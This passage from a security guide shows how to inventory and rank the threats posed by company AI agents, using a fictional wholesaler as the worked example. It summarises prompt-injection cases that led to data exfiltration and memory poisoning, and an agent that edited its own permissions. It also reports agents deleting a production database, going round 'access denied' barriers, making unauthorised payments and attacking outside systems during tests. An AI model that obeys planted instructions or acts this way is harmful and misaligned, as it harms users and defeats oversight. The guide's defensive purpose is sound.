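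The test also only checked whether the right fields existed. It didn't measure whether reviewers would notice more risks with AgentRiskBOM than with a simple spreadsheet. A fairer test would use risks that someone else chose, such as OWASP's ten, and give reviewers different records of the same agents.

Whatever the right percentage is, the older lists do leave out important information. A list of software components might show that an agent includes an email library, but not whether the agent can email customers without approval.

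AgentRiskBOM also depends on accurate entries, as Dutta and Moharir acknowledge. Their 13 agents had public documentation, but an agent that a finance manager built in an afternoon may have none. Somebody would have to open its settings to see which tools it can use.

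## Listing the threats to each agent

Once an agent is in the register, the team can list the ways it could cause harm. The table below sorts these into ten groups by how the harm begins, which usually determines what could stop it. The groups combine OWASP's ten risks for agents (ASI01 to ASI10) with the five classes of risk in the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, so the team can cover both lists in one pass. The OWASP names follow Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, which briefly defines each one.

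| How harm begins | OWASP risk | Five Eyes class | Register fields to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text the agent reads | ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Behaviour | Sources of untrusted text; tools |
| Excess or borrowed privilege | ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation; ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Privilege | Purpose; tools; data; whose credentials |
| Stolen or shared credentials | ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Privilege | Whose credentials; off switch |
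| Compromised tools, plug-ins and suppliers | ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Structural; design and configuration | Tools; model and supplier |
| Poisoned memory | ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Behaviour (closest match) | Memory; sources of untrusted text |
| Code execution | ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Design and configuration | Tools; whose credentials |
| Messages between agents and cascading failure | ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication; ASI08 Cascading failures | Structural | Other agents it can call |
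| Harmful action with no attacker | ASI10 Rogue agents; ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | Behaviour | Purpose; tools; off switch |
| People trusting the agent too much | ASI09 Human–agent trust exploitation | Accountability (closest match) | Approval points; owner |
| Actions nobody can trace | None | Accountability | Logs; whose credentials |

The two lists don't match exactly. OWASP has no separate entry for actions that nobody can trace, which is a good reason to use the Five Eyes guidance as well. The guidance has no class specifically for poisoned memory or for people who trust an agent too much, so the table gives the closest class. OWASP's "rogue agents" also include agents that an attacker has taken over, but the matching row in the table covers only harm that involves no attacker.

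For each agent and threat group, the team should write down an event specific enough to test, such as "Hidden text in an email gets the refund agent to send a customer's address to a stranger" rather than "prompt injection." If a group doesn't apply, the team should record why (for example, "keeps no memory between runs"), because a later change could make it apply. The team can start with hostile text and excess privilege, which need only the first-week fields.

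### Hostile text the agent reads

Prompt injection can do harm when an agent reads outsiders' text and has a tool that an attacker can use. Outsiders' text includes emails, web pages, shared documents, calendar invitations and tool results. The register has a field for each condition, so the exposed agents are the ones with entries in both.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several other organisations, analyses eleven attacks that security researchers had published against real products. In one, from 2024, the attacker sent a message containing hidden instructions to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. When the user asked Copilot to summarise the message, Copilot searched for private information, such as emails, and put it into a harmless-looking link. If the user clicked the link, the information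 went to the attacker.

Copilot had another email leak, EchoLeak, in 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) uses it as its example of a hijacked goal.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* finds that all eleven attacks relied on the product's failure to control where information could flow. Either private data could leave or untrusted text could reach a powerful tool. Ten of the eleven come from one researcher, Johann Rehberger, so the pattern may partly reflect what Rehberger looks for. The attacks also show what is possible but not how often criminals do it.

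Even so, the first control to check is the limit on where the agent can send data. The retailer could use ordinary code to restrict the refund agent's replies to the email address on the customer's account. Hidden text could still change what a reply says, but it couldn't redirect the reply to someone else.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, provides the best comparison between models. It ran public competitions in which people planted instructions to make agents leak or destroy data, compromise systems or move money. It then built a standard test from about 1,800 attacks that worked well across different models. The version Anthropic reports has 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and computer use (operating programs through a screen).

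Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, both from September 2026, report results. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | Anthropic |
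| GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not stated | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Anthropic adds that most models from other companies had rates between 24% and 53% within 15 attempts. The two companies' figures are only roughly comparable, because they used slightly different sets of attacks and different safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra result is for a version with safeguards on. The Claude models ran without Anthropic's protections against prompt injection, but with other filters.

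A model's score can also get worse when the model hasn't changed. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 on an earlier version of the test. The rate rose to 4.8% on a later version with more scenarios and attacks.

Attacks that adapt to their target succeed far more often than attacks from a fixed list. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios, then gave the strongest version 200 attempts at each one. Against Claude Fable 5.1, 57% of attempts succeeded, and at least one worked in 38 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic added filters that inspect the results of tool calls, the rate fell to 13%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

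Anthropic considers this test much more favourable to the attacker than real conditions, because real attackers usually can't practise on their target. That is probably true of an agent that runs only inside one company, but it is less true of a product that anyone can use. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant that an attacker could try out on a private project before moving on to a more valuable one.

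If an agent can fall back on another model, the register should list that model too in the "model and supplier" field. In the Shade test, Anthropic's cybersecurity filter sent about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

Results were much better for agents that use a web browser. Anthropic tried attacks in 110 browser environments, ten times in each. Without safeguards, 2.6% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, and with Anthropic's strongest safeguards none did. But the attacks came from tests on an older model, so the results are weaker evidence about an attacker who adapts.

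A low rate per attempt still matters because attempts are cheap. Suppose each malicious email has a 1% chance of working. It then has a 99% chance of failing, and the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts usually aren't independent, because an agent that resists an attack once will often resist it again. Suppose half of all agents resist every attempt and the other half give way 2% of the time. The average rate per attempt is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker will have succeeded against fewer agents:

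0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 43%

Test results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, follow this pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The formula therefore overstates the danger from an attacker who repeats similar attacks, though an attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than the formula predicts.

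An attacker can also send the same email to many companies. If the email works 0.1% of the time, sending it to 1,000 similar agents will compromise one of them on average.

People disagree about how much to rely on making models more resistant to attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a company should treat the model as untrusted and enforce its limits outside it. A second model that checks the first can help, but attackers can try to fool that one too. Anthropic's filters, for example, stopped most but not all of Shade's otherwise successful attacks. For the refund agent, a more resistant model makes an attack less likely to succeed, while a refund cap limits the loss if one does. The retailer should check the cap first, because it works the same way whichever model the agent uses.

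### Excess or borrowed privilege

To find excess privilege, the team compares each agent's purpose with the tools and data it can access. The team lists any access the agent doesn't need for that purpose as a threat, even if nobody has thought of a way to misuse it.

Devin, a coding agent, had a tool that could make a program on its machine available over the internet, so that developers could test their work. Rehberger planted instructions on a web page that got Devin to use this tool to publish all of its files. The tool worked as designed, but nothing limited what it could make public.

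Borrowed privilege comes from the person whose account the agent uses. ChatGPT Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, could visit sites where its user had already logged in. In another of the eleven attacks, the attacker exploited this access without needing the user's password. Operator followed instructions on a GitHub page to copy the user's personal details from one of those sites, then pasted them into the attacker's page.

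For excess privilege, the first check is whether someone has removed the tools and rights the job doesn't need, and for borrowed privilege, it is whether the agent has its own account. A browser agent can use a separate profile logged in only to the sites its task needs.

### Stolen or shared credentials

An attacker who copies an agent's key may be able to use it without going through the agent. Limits in the agent's instructions and approval steps in the program that hosts the agent would then have no effect. Limits in the payment system would still work, because the attacker has to go through that system to move money.

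The Australian Signals Directorate warns that keys are easier to steal when they never change, when several agents share them or when a company protects them poorly. Agents are attractive targets because they often hold keys to several systems. Monitoring may miss an attacker who uses a trusted agent's identity, since the activity can look normal.

In 2025, a researcher at the security company Zenity showed that a malicious ticket in Jira, a system for tracking tasks, could make the coding assistant Cursor leak secret keys from a project and cloud credentials from the developer's computer. The attack worked only if the developer had turned off the approval step. In 2024, a flaw in DeepSeek's chatbot let a malicious file expose the token that kept a user logged in, which gave the attacker full access to the user's account.

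The credentials field shows which agents share an account, but the team should also look for keys that an agent can read but doesn't need, such as the forgotten key to the customer database on the retailer's server. The team should first check whether each agent has its own short-lived credential that someone can cancel without stopping anything else. An attacker can do much less with a stolen key that expires after an hour than with one that works for a year.

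### Compromised tools, plug-ins and suppliers

A tool can harm an agent in two ways. Its software may be malicious, as with any program, and the text it returns may contain instructions that the model follows. The retailer's delivery-tracking tool could therefore harm the refund agent by returning a false status message, even if the tool has no access to payments.

Attackers can sometimes get an agent to use a malicious tool without breaking into a supplier. The Australian Signals Directorate describes "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a name that looks legitimate. Agents also choose tools partly by their descriptions, and they more often pick tools with persuasive ones. An agent could therefore choose a malicious tool with a flattering description over the genuine one if it has access to both.

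In 2025, an attacker hijacked a coding extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use the case as an example of tool misuse, because the agent turned legitimate tools to destructive ends. Their example of a supply chain attack is an exploit involving GitHub's MCP server. In an inventory sorted by how harm begins, the Amazon Q case also belongs under supply chain attacks, because the harm began with the extension. Incidents will often fit two groups, and recording each one once, with the right control, matters more than settling which group is correct.

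The first control to check is an approved list of tools that specifies the version of each. A list of names alone doesn't help if a supplier's next update is malicious. But restricting each tool to its approved version also delays security fixes, so the retailer could hold ordinary updates until somebody has tested them and use a faster process for urgent ones.

### Poisoned memory

In 2024, Rehberger found a way to plant instructions in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app through a document or website. Because the instructions stayed in memory, the app kept sending the user's later conversations to a server the attacker controlled, even after the user closed the document.

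An attacker who can write to an agent's memory through prompt injection needs to succeed only once, perhaps weeks before the theft. The delay also makes the cause harder to find, since the email that put the note there may be gone by the time the harm appears.

OWASP's definition of this risk covers the document collections an agent searches for answers as well as the agent's notes, so the memory field should list both. If the refund agent looks up the returns policy on a company wiki, anyone who can edit that page can change which refunds the agent treats as allowed.

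The team should first check who and what can write to the agent's memory. The refund agent could take a customer's refund history from staff records and never save claims from emails as facts. Someone should also be able to read the memory and restore an earlier version. Otherwise, the only safe response to an attack may be to delete everything the agent has stored.

### Code execution

An agent that can write and run its own code can do anything its account and computer allow, so its list of tools no longer shows everything it can do. The team should therefore flag every agent that has a command line or a code interpreter, then check what else is on the same machine.

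In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM tested two unnamed commercial agent products. One was an assistant that investigated bugs reported on GitHub. A stranger could file a bug report with hidden instructions, and when the project's owner asked the assistant to look at it, the assistant ran the stranger's commands on its server. The developers had tried to limit the assistant to safe commands, but the limits failed. From the server, the testers could reach copies of other projects that used the assistant.

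The second product let customers build their own agents. These agents ran code on a server with unrestricted internet access, and the testers found sensitive internal files there. Files also remained after a session ended, so one customer might have seen another's data. In one test, the model identified that its code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway.

Both products came from companies with formal security reviews, though two products are too few to show how common such flaws are. The GitHub assistant's developers had assumed their existing servers were secure enough because ordinary applications already ran on them safely.

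A sandbox is the first control to check. It should have no stored keys, connect only to approved addresses and delete its files after each run. The agent should also be unable to edit its own settings. In another of the eleven attacks, the coding agent Amp could edit the file that set which commands it could run without approval, so an attacker could make it give itself permission.

### Messages between agents and cascading failure

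Agents often treat each other's messages as fact. An attacker could exploit this by forging a message, altering a real one or resending an old one. An accidental error can spread the same way, as with a false return from the warehouse agent.

There is less evidence for this group of threats than for hostile text or code execution. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an incident for most risks in their announcement of OWASP's list, but none for messages between agents or cascading failures. The Five Eyes agencies rely on hypothetical scenarios.

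OpenAI tested its models on a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board, where planted messages urged agents to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol are probably much higher than in normal use. The test still shows that a model can follow instructions from other agents when nobody has asked it to work with them.

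The field for other agents shows only the links that somebody set up. The team should also look for places where two agents can both write, such as a shared folder or mailbox, because messages can pass through those too.

The Five Eyes agencies recommend that agents prove their identity to each other on every call. This stops forged messages, but not false ones from a genuine sender. The more important check for the retailer is whether the payment system confirms a return against the warehouse's own scan before it pays. A limit on calls and spending would also stop two agents that keep passing a task back and forth.

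### Harmful action with no attacker

On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it.

The agency calls this specification gaming, which means achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In the joint guidance's example, an agent told to keep a computer running as much as possible turns off security updates to avoid restarts. The team can look for similar problems by reading each agent's purpose and asking what the worst way to achieve it would be. For example, an agent meant to close support tickets quickly could refund everyone who complains.

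Agents can also make mistakes. In 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live production database. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use this incident as their example of a rogue agent. In the case that Lin and colleagues described, an agent leaked card details by sending them to an auditor, also without an attacker's involvement.

OpenAI has measured how often its models cause this kind of harm. It tested them in simulated workplaces with email, web browsers and sales software, using ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions to make the tasks difficult. Every task had a safe way to finish. The table shows how often a model did something harmful, such as making an unauthorised payment or leaking data, and how telling the model when to ask for approval affected that rate.

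| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol, told when to ask | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, told when to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaked data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The rates are higher than they would be in routine work because the tasks were so difficult, but the comparison is still useful. Telling the models when to ask helped the older one a lot and the newer one very little. The newer model still made unauthorised payments, which is another reason to have the payment system, not the model, enforce approval.

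In another OpenAI test, models met barriers such as an "access denied" message. GPT-6 Astra looked for another way to finish the task in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these situations had low stakes, but the behaviour resembles the gym assistant's.

Two far more serious incidents happened in July 2026. In one, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal cybersecurity tests. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, no outside attacker directed them, and OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safeguards for the tests. In the other, a Claude model attacked an open-source project during a UK safety test. A refund agent has neither the tools nor the task for such attacks, so these incidents matter most to companies that give agents hacking tools or wide internet access.

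Security leaders should first check whether the agent can take any irreversible actions, such as deleting records or sending money. An ordinary program should block those actions or hold them for approval, and the company should keep backups that the agent can't reach. These controls also work if an attacker caused the action. The off switch also helps, but it may be too slow to stop an agent that can delete a database in seconds.

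### People trusting the agent too much

Approval by a person is a common safeguard, but it fails if the person can't see what they are approving. Eykholt and colleagues tested a GitHub assistant whose makers said that users consented to everything it did when they asked it to look at a bug report. But an attacker could hide instructions that the assistant received and the user couldn't see on the page, so a user who agreed to an investigation hadn't agreed to the attacker's commands.

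An agent's own explanation can also mislead people. Language models can produce plausible but false statements, and a busy manager may accept one such as "The customer returned the kettle on Monday" without checking. An attacker who controls the agent could have it write whatever explanation is most likely to win approval.

More approval requests won't necessarily help. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends requiring approval when Copilot reads sensitive data, but rejects requiring it for every page a browser agent visits, because users may lack the patience or knowledge to judge each one. The developers who turned off approvals in Cursor may have found them tiresome too. A manager who gets 60 refund requests an hour has at most a minute for each.

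The team should therefore check what an approval screen shows before counting approval as a control. For a refund, the screen should show the amount, the card and the return record, taken from the company's systems rather than the agent's summary. The team can also count how often people reject requests. If a manager has approved 500 in a row, it could mean that the agent is very reliable or that the manager isn't reading the requests.

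### Actions nobody can trace

A company that can't trace an agent's actions may not notice harm until a customer complains, and then may not know what to fix. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a mistaken payment that several agents contributed to. Each agent made a small decision and kept its own log, so nobody could tell which one had caused the error.

More logging doesn't solve this by itself. Agents produce long, repetitive logs that make the important steps hard to find. In the IBM tests, the existing monitoring didn't flag the attacks because the activity came from a trusted internal service. The products also didn't always record what the agent had read or why it chose an action.

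The logs field may show only that logging is on, so the first check is to trace one real action. For a refund from last week, the retailer could look for the email that prompted it, the agent's request to the payment system and the payment. If these records share no reference number, someone has to match them by time, which becomes difficult when the agent handles several emails at once. The retailer should have the host program number each email and attach that number to every resulting tool call. The program should do this rather than the agent, because an agent following an attacker's instructions could record a false number.

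## Ranking the threats, with a worked example

A team that checks twelve agents against ten groups of threats may end up with a hundred rows in its inventory and time to fix only five this month. It can make a first ranking from what each agent has the power to do, which it can find out. The standard method multiplies the likelihood of each harm by the damage it would do, but nobody knows the likelihoods, and neither the incident surveys nor the prompt injection tests supply them.

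### Three yes-or-no questions

The team can begin by asking the same questions about every agent:

1. Does it read text that an outsider could have written?
2. Can it reach private data?
3. Can it send information out, or change anything outside itself?

The software developer Simon Willison described this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), though his version of the third question covers only sending. An agent with all three abilities can give away data without anyone breaking into a system. A successful prompt injection gets the agent to look up the private data and send it to the attacker, and the agent has permission to do both.

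The theft fails if any of the three is missing. The attacker needs outside text to give the agent instructions, private data to steal, and a way to send that data out.

Ordinary access controls can miss this kind of theft because they check each request separately. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a system that would track what an agent has read. If the agent opened a confidential file, the system could block it from sending anything outside for the rest of the session.

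The team should answer the questions for the whole agent, because the three "yes" answers can come from different suppliers' tools. An email tool can produce all three on its own, since strangers can write to the mailbox, the mailbox holds private messages, and the tool can send them on. A tool that only loads web pages or images also counts as able to send data, because it can pass data to an attacker inside the address it requests.

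Willison's test covers only data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers*. The retailer's refund agent could pay a thief without revealing any data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) credits Willison and widens the third property to include changing the state of a system, for example by editing a record. Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in one session until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If it needs all three, a person or another reliable check should supervise it.

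Willison welcomed the rule, but later added an objection to *New prompt injection papers*: an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even if it has no access to private data. An agent that reads public comments and edits the company's website would be one example. Two yeses are therefore not always safe, and it matters which two they are:

| Outside text | Private data | Sends or changes | What could happen |
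|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | An outsider steals data or makes harmful changes |
| Yes | No | Yes | An outsider makes harmful changes |
| Yes | Yes | No | An outsider misleads whoever reads the agent's answer |
| No | Yes | Yes | A mistake or a dishonest employee leaks data or does damage |

Agents with three yeses come first, followed by those that combine outside text with the power to send or change things.

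Turning one "yes" into a "no" can also make an agent safer. Meta gives the example of an email assistant. Its developers could let it read mail only from trusted senders, run it in a test environment without real data, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Willison writes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that restricting what an agent can send is usually easiest, because the agent remains useful for most of its work.

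Newer models may make the questions less urgent. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code in auto mode, where software rather than the user decides whether to allow each action. In July 2026, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. Willison would like more independent confirmation.

Willison's November 2025 post describes a study in which researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. In their original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The defences are older than the models in the July test, so the result may not hold for those models. For now, a resistant model is a reason to move an agent down within its group, but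 not to remove it from the group.

### Reversibility, reach and approval

Many useful agents will get three yeses, so the team needs a way to rank them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for CISOs, suggests looking at what an agent can affect, which actions it can complete without another decision, and how hard those actions are to undo. OpenAI sells agents, so it benefits if companies feel able to deploy them, but a team can apply this advice to any supplier's product.

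The team can first ask how easily the harm from an agent could be undone. A wrong database entry is a minor problem if there is a backup from last night. A payment to a stranger may be impossible to recover within hours, and a stolen customer address can't be taken back. For each agent, the team should write down the effect that would be hardest to undo.

Next, the team should assess the reach of the agent's credentials. This includes everything they open, even systems the agent has never used, because an attacker or a model error could take the agent outside its normal routine.

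OpenAI's guide counts only the harm that remains possible with the company's controls in place. This is the right measure if somebody has tested the controls. A payment limit that exists only in a design document shouldn't make an agent rank as less risky.

The last of the three is whether a person decides before anything serious happens. That decision has to cover the serious action itself. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing commits the company to a new contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. Approval can also come too late. If a person checks each email an agent drafts, they may stop the email, but the agent has already read the confidential file and could disclose it another way.

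People also approve actions they shouldn't. In a study published by Anthropic and reported by Willison, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission before acting. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic estimated that auto mode would have blocked 89% of the same actions.

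Anthropic benefits from this comparison because it had just made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans. Paid testers also have less to lose than a finance manager approving a real payment. But these caveats are unlikely to fully explain such a low refusal rate, so human approval is best used only as a tiebreaker between otherwise similar agents.

If an agent's live key sits where many people can copy it, the agent belongs in the top group whatever its three answers are, because a thief can use the key without going through the agent.

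### Why multiplying scores can mislead

Many companies score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Suppose the retailer gives a likelihood of 5 to anything that happens weekly and 2 to anything that happens about once in ten years. An impact of 3 means a loss of at least £1,000, and 5 means a loss of more than £1 million.

| Threat | Likelihood × impact | Score | Average cost per year |
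|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken refunds, £1,000 every week | 5 × 3 | 15 | 52 × £1,000 = £52,000 |
| Theft of the customer database, £2 million once in ten years | 2 × 5 | 10 | 0.1 × £2,000,000 = £200,000 |

The mistaken refunds get the higher score, although the theft costs almost four times as much on average. The scores only show order. In this example, an impact of 5 is 2,000 times worse than an impact of 3, but multiplying the scores makes it count as less than twice as bad.

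Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells a similar case, based on a US military standard, from the risk analyst Anthony Cox. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week. Another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably count as "frequent", but the standard's ratings depend on the size of each spill, so the larger weekly loss is rated "medium" and the smaller one "high".

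Cox also showed that such a table can do worse than random guessing when frequent harms tend to be small and rare ones large. Threats to agents probably follow that pattern, with many small mistakes and a few disastrous thefts.

The FAIR Institute has a stake in this argument because it promotes a method of estimating risk in monetary terms. Its page *Jack Jones on the Problem with “Risk Scores”* quotes the method's creator, who accepts simple rating scales but objects to multiplying the ratings together. Krisper goes further and wants companies to replace the tables with a simulation. Companies would estimate a realistic range for each quantity, then have a computer simulate thousands of possible years.

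Estimating a threat's average yearly cost works well for a company with records of past losses. For an agent that started work in September, the range of estimates may be too wide to help. If the yearly chance of a £2 million theft is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 5, the average yearly cost is between £2,000 and £400,000. That range reflects the real uncertainty, but it could put the threat at either end of the list.

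Sorting by yes-or-no answers avoids the arithmetic because it compares agents on one point at a time, but it can put them in the wrong order. An agent with three yeses and access to a few phone numbers would rank above one that reads public comments and can delete the company's website. The team should correct cases like this by hand and write down the reason.

### Two published alternatives

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, then choosing safeguards to match. Classifying actions rather than whole agents lets a team limit the refund agent's payments without placing an unnecessary limit on its order lookups.

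But the agencies give no scale for any of the three and don't explain how to estimate likelihood. The advice appears in their guidance on human approval, and it suits that purpose better than ranking. A team could use the three questions to decide which agent to examine first, then classify that agent's actions by impact and reversibility to decide which should require human approval.

The agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice strictly would have few agents with three yeses, and probably no invoice agent.

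AgentRiskBOM, Dutta and Moharir's record format, places agents on a grid according to how much they do on their own (levels such as A3 and A4) and the risk tier of their most dangerous tool (tiers such as T4 and T5). Seven of the 13 open-source agents in their test fell in the high-risk corner, at A3 or above and T4 or above. Dutta and Moharir say this result helps decide what to review first but doesn't establish whether an agent is safe.

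A grid that puts more than half the agents in the top group still leaves the team with a lot to sort, so Dutta and Moharir also calculate a score out of 100 from six factors, including data sensitivity and missing controls. AutoGPT scored highest, at 71, and was the only agent labelled "High". None was labelled "Critical", and the other twelve fell under the two labels between "High" and "Low".

They checked the score against a second formula with different weights. The two formulas ranked the agents fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would be a perfect match), but gave the same label to only six of the 13 agents (46%). The order is therefore more trustworthy than the labels, though similar rankings don't show that either formula correctly identifies which agents cause harm.

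The grid is most useful to a company with hundreds of agents, because software can fill it in from existing records. The paper doesn't define the levels, so a team filling in the grid by hand would have to write its own definitions. The grid also leaves out whether the agent reads text from outsiders, which is the easiest way for a stranger to influence it.

### Six agents at an invented company

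Brackwater is an invented wholesaler of plumbing parts with 300 employees and 60,000 customers. Its security team has found six agents:

| Agent | Outside text | Private data | Sends or changes | Reach of its credentials | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice approval | Yes: suppliers' invoices | Yes: contracts and prices | Yes: pays and emails suppliers | Payments to bank accounts already on file | Above £5,000 |
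| Support tickets | Yes: customers' messages | Yes: customer accounts | Yes: emails replies | All 60,000 accounts, read-only | None |
| Coding assistants on 40 laptops | Yes: web pages and outside code | Yes: source code and saved keys | Yes: run commands | Live systems, from nine of the laptops | Each developer, but switched off on 12 laptops |
| Read-only HR chatbot | No: only HR can edit its sources | Yes: leave and sickness records | No | Records of all 300 employees | None |
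| Meeting-notes add-on | Yes: invitations and emails | Yes: mail and calendars | Yes: emails notes to everyone invited | Mailboxes of the 23 employees who clicked "Allow" | None |
| Abandoned reporting script | No: the company's own sales figures | Yes: sales database | No: saved reports to a folder | Every customer record, with the right to change it | None |

Three HR officers use the chatbot, and all are authorized to see the records. The reporting script once ran weekly and used a language model to choose which sales figures to look up. The analyst who wrote it left in March, and somebody turned off its schedule. The script's access token still works and sits in a shared folder that any employee can open.

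Two of the team's threat-inventory rows look like this:

| Agent and owner | What it can reach | How it could cause harm | Controls in place | Evidence that they work | Last checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice approval; finance manager | Supplier emails, contracts and prices; pays and emails suppliers | Hidden text in an invoice gets the agent to pay for goods that never arrived | The payment system pays only bank accounts on file and holds anything above £5,000 for the finance manager | The system refused all ten test invoices that named a new bank account; nobody has tested a run of small invoices | 14 October 2026 |
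| Reporting script; no owner, so the security team has taken it over | Reads and changes every customer record | Someone copies the token from the shared folder and takes the customer database | None | None; the token still worked when the team tried it | 2 December 2026 |

Four of the six agents have three yeses. The reporting script has only one, the same as the HR chatbot, but its exposed token moves it into the top group. The team then orders those five by the worst effect each could have, the reach of its credentials and the approval it needs:

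| Rank | Agent | Main reason | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coding assistants | They can reach live systems, and 12 laptops have no approval step | Replace the keys to live systems with keys to test systems |
| 2 | Reporting script | Anyone with the token can copy or alter every customer record | Revoke the token |
| 3 | Support tickets | A planted instruction could send out any customer's details | Let each run read only the account of the customer who wrote in |
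| 4 | Meeting-notes add-on | It reads confidential mail, but only from 23 people | Withdraw its access to mail and leave it the calendars |
| 5 | Invoice approval | A tested control limits where the money can go | Cap the total it can pay in a day |
| 6 | HR chatbot | It reads no outside text and has no way to send | Confirm that its answers can't load images from the web |

The first action for the coding assistants, which Willison recommends, is to ensure that any credentials they can see belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits. Developers can keep using the assistants, but a stolen key would no longer open the customer database.

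The team should revoke the script's token first, even though the coding assistants rank higher, because it takes a few minutes. Before revoking it, the team should check whether anything else uses the token. Deleting the script isn't enough, because a copied token would still work. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations.

The invoice agent ranks fifth because a false invoice would normally send money to a real supplier, and Brackwater could ask for it back. It still needs the daily cap because twenty invoices for £4,900 each would pass below the £5,000 threshold and cost the company £98,000.

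Some of these positions are close. Another team might put the add-on above the support agent if the finance director were one of the 23. The order wouldn't matter much, since the first actions for both are small enough to finish in the same week.

### How two new tools change the HR chatbot's rank

In January, Brackwater's HR department wants help with customers' complaints about staff. The company gives the chatbot access to support tickets and an email tool, so that it can summarise complaints and write to the managers concerned.

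| HR chatbot | Outside text | Private data | Sends or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | No | Yes | No |
| With tickets only | Yes | Yes | No |
| With email only | No | Yes | Yes |
| With both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A stranger can now file a complaint containing hidden instructions. When an HR officer asks for a summary of the week's complaints, the chatbot may collect employees' sickness records and email them to the stranger. The chatbot has the same private data and language model as before.

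The chatbot moves from sixth place to third, assuming the other agents haven't changed. It now ranks above the support agent because sickness records are more sensitive than customers' order details, and because its email tool can send messages to any address.

A reviewer who looked at either tool alone could reasonably have approved it. OpenAI therefore recommends reviewing capabilities in combination, and warns about giving an agent both access to sensitive data and a way to send it out. The company deploying the agent should keep a new capability switched off until that review is finished.

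Brackwater could bring the rank back down by having the mail server reject any message the chatbot sends outside the company. A planted instruction could still send one employee's records to another, but not to the stranger. A stricter option is to split the work between two agents, so that the one reading complaints has no access to HR records and the one reading the records never sees a complaint.

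Meta suggests another design, where an agent starts with internet access and permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This suits research better than it suits Brackwater's complaints chatbot, which has to write to managers at the end.

### Two common errors

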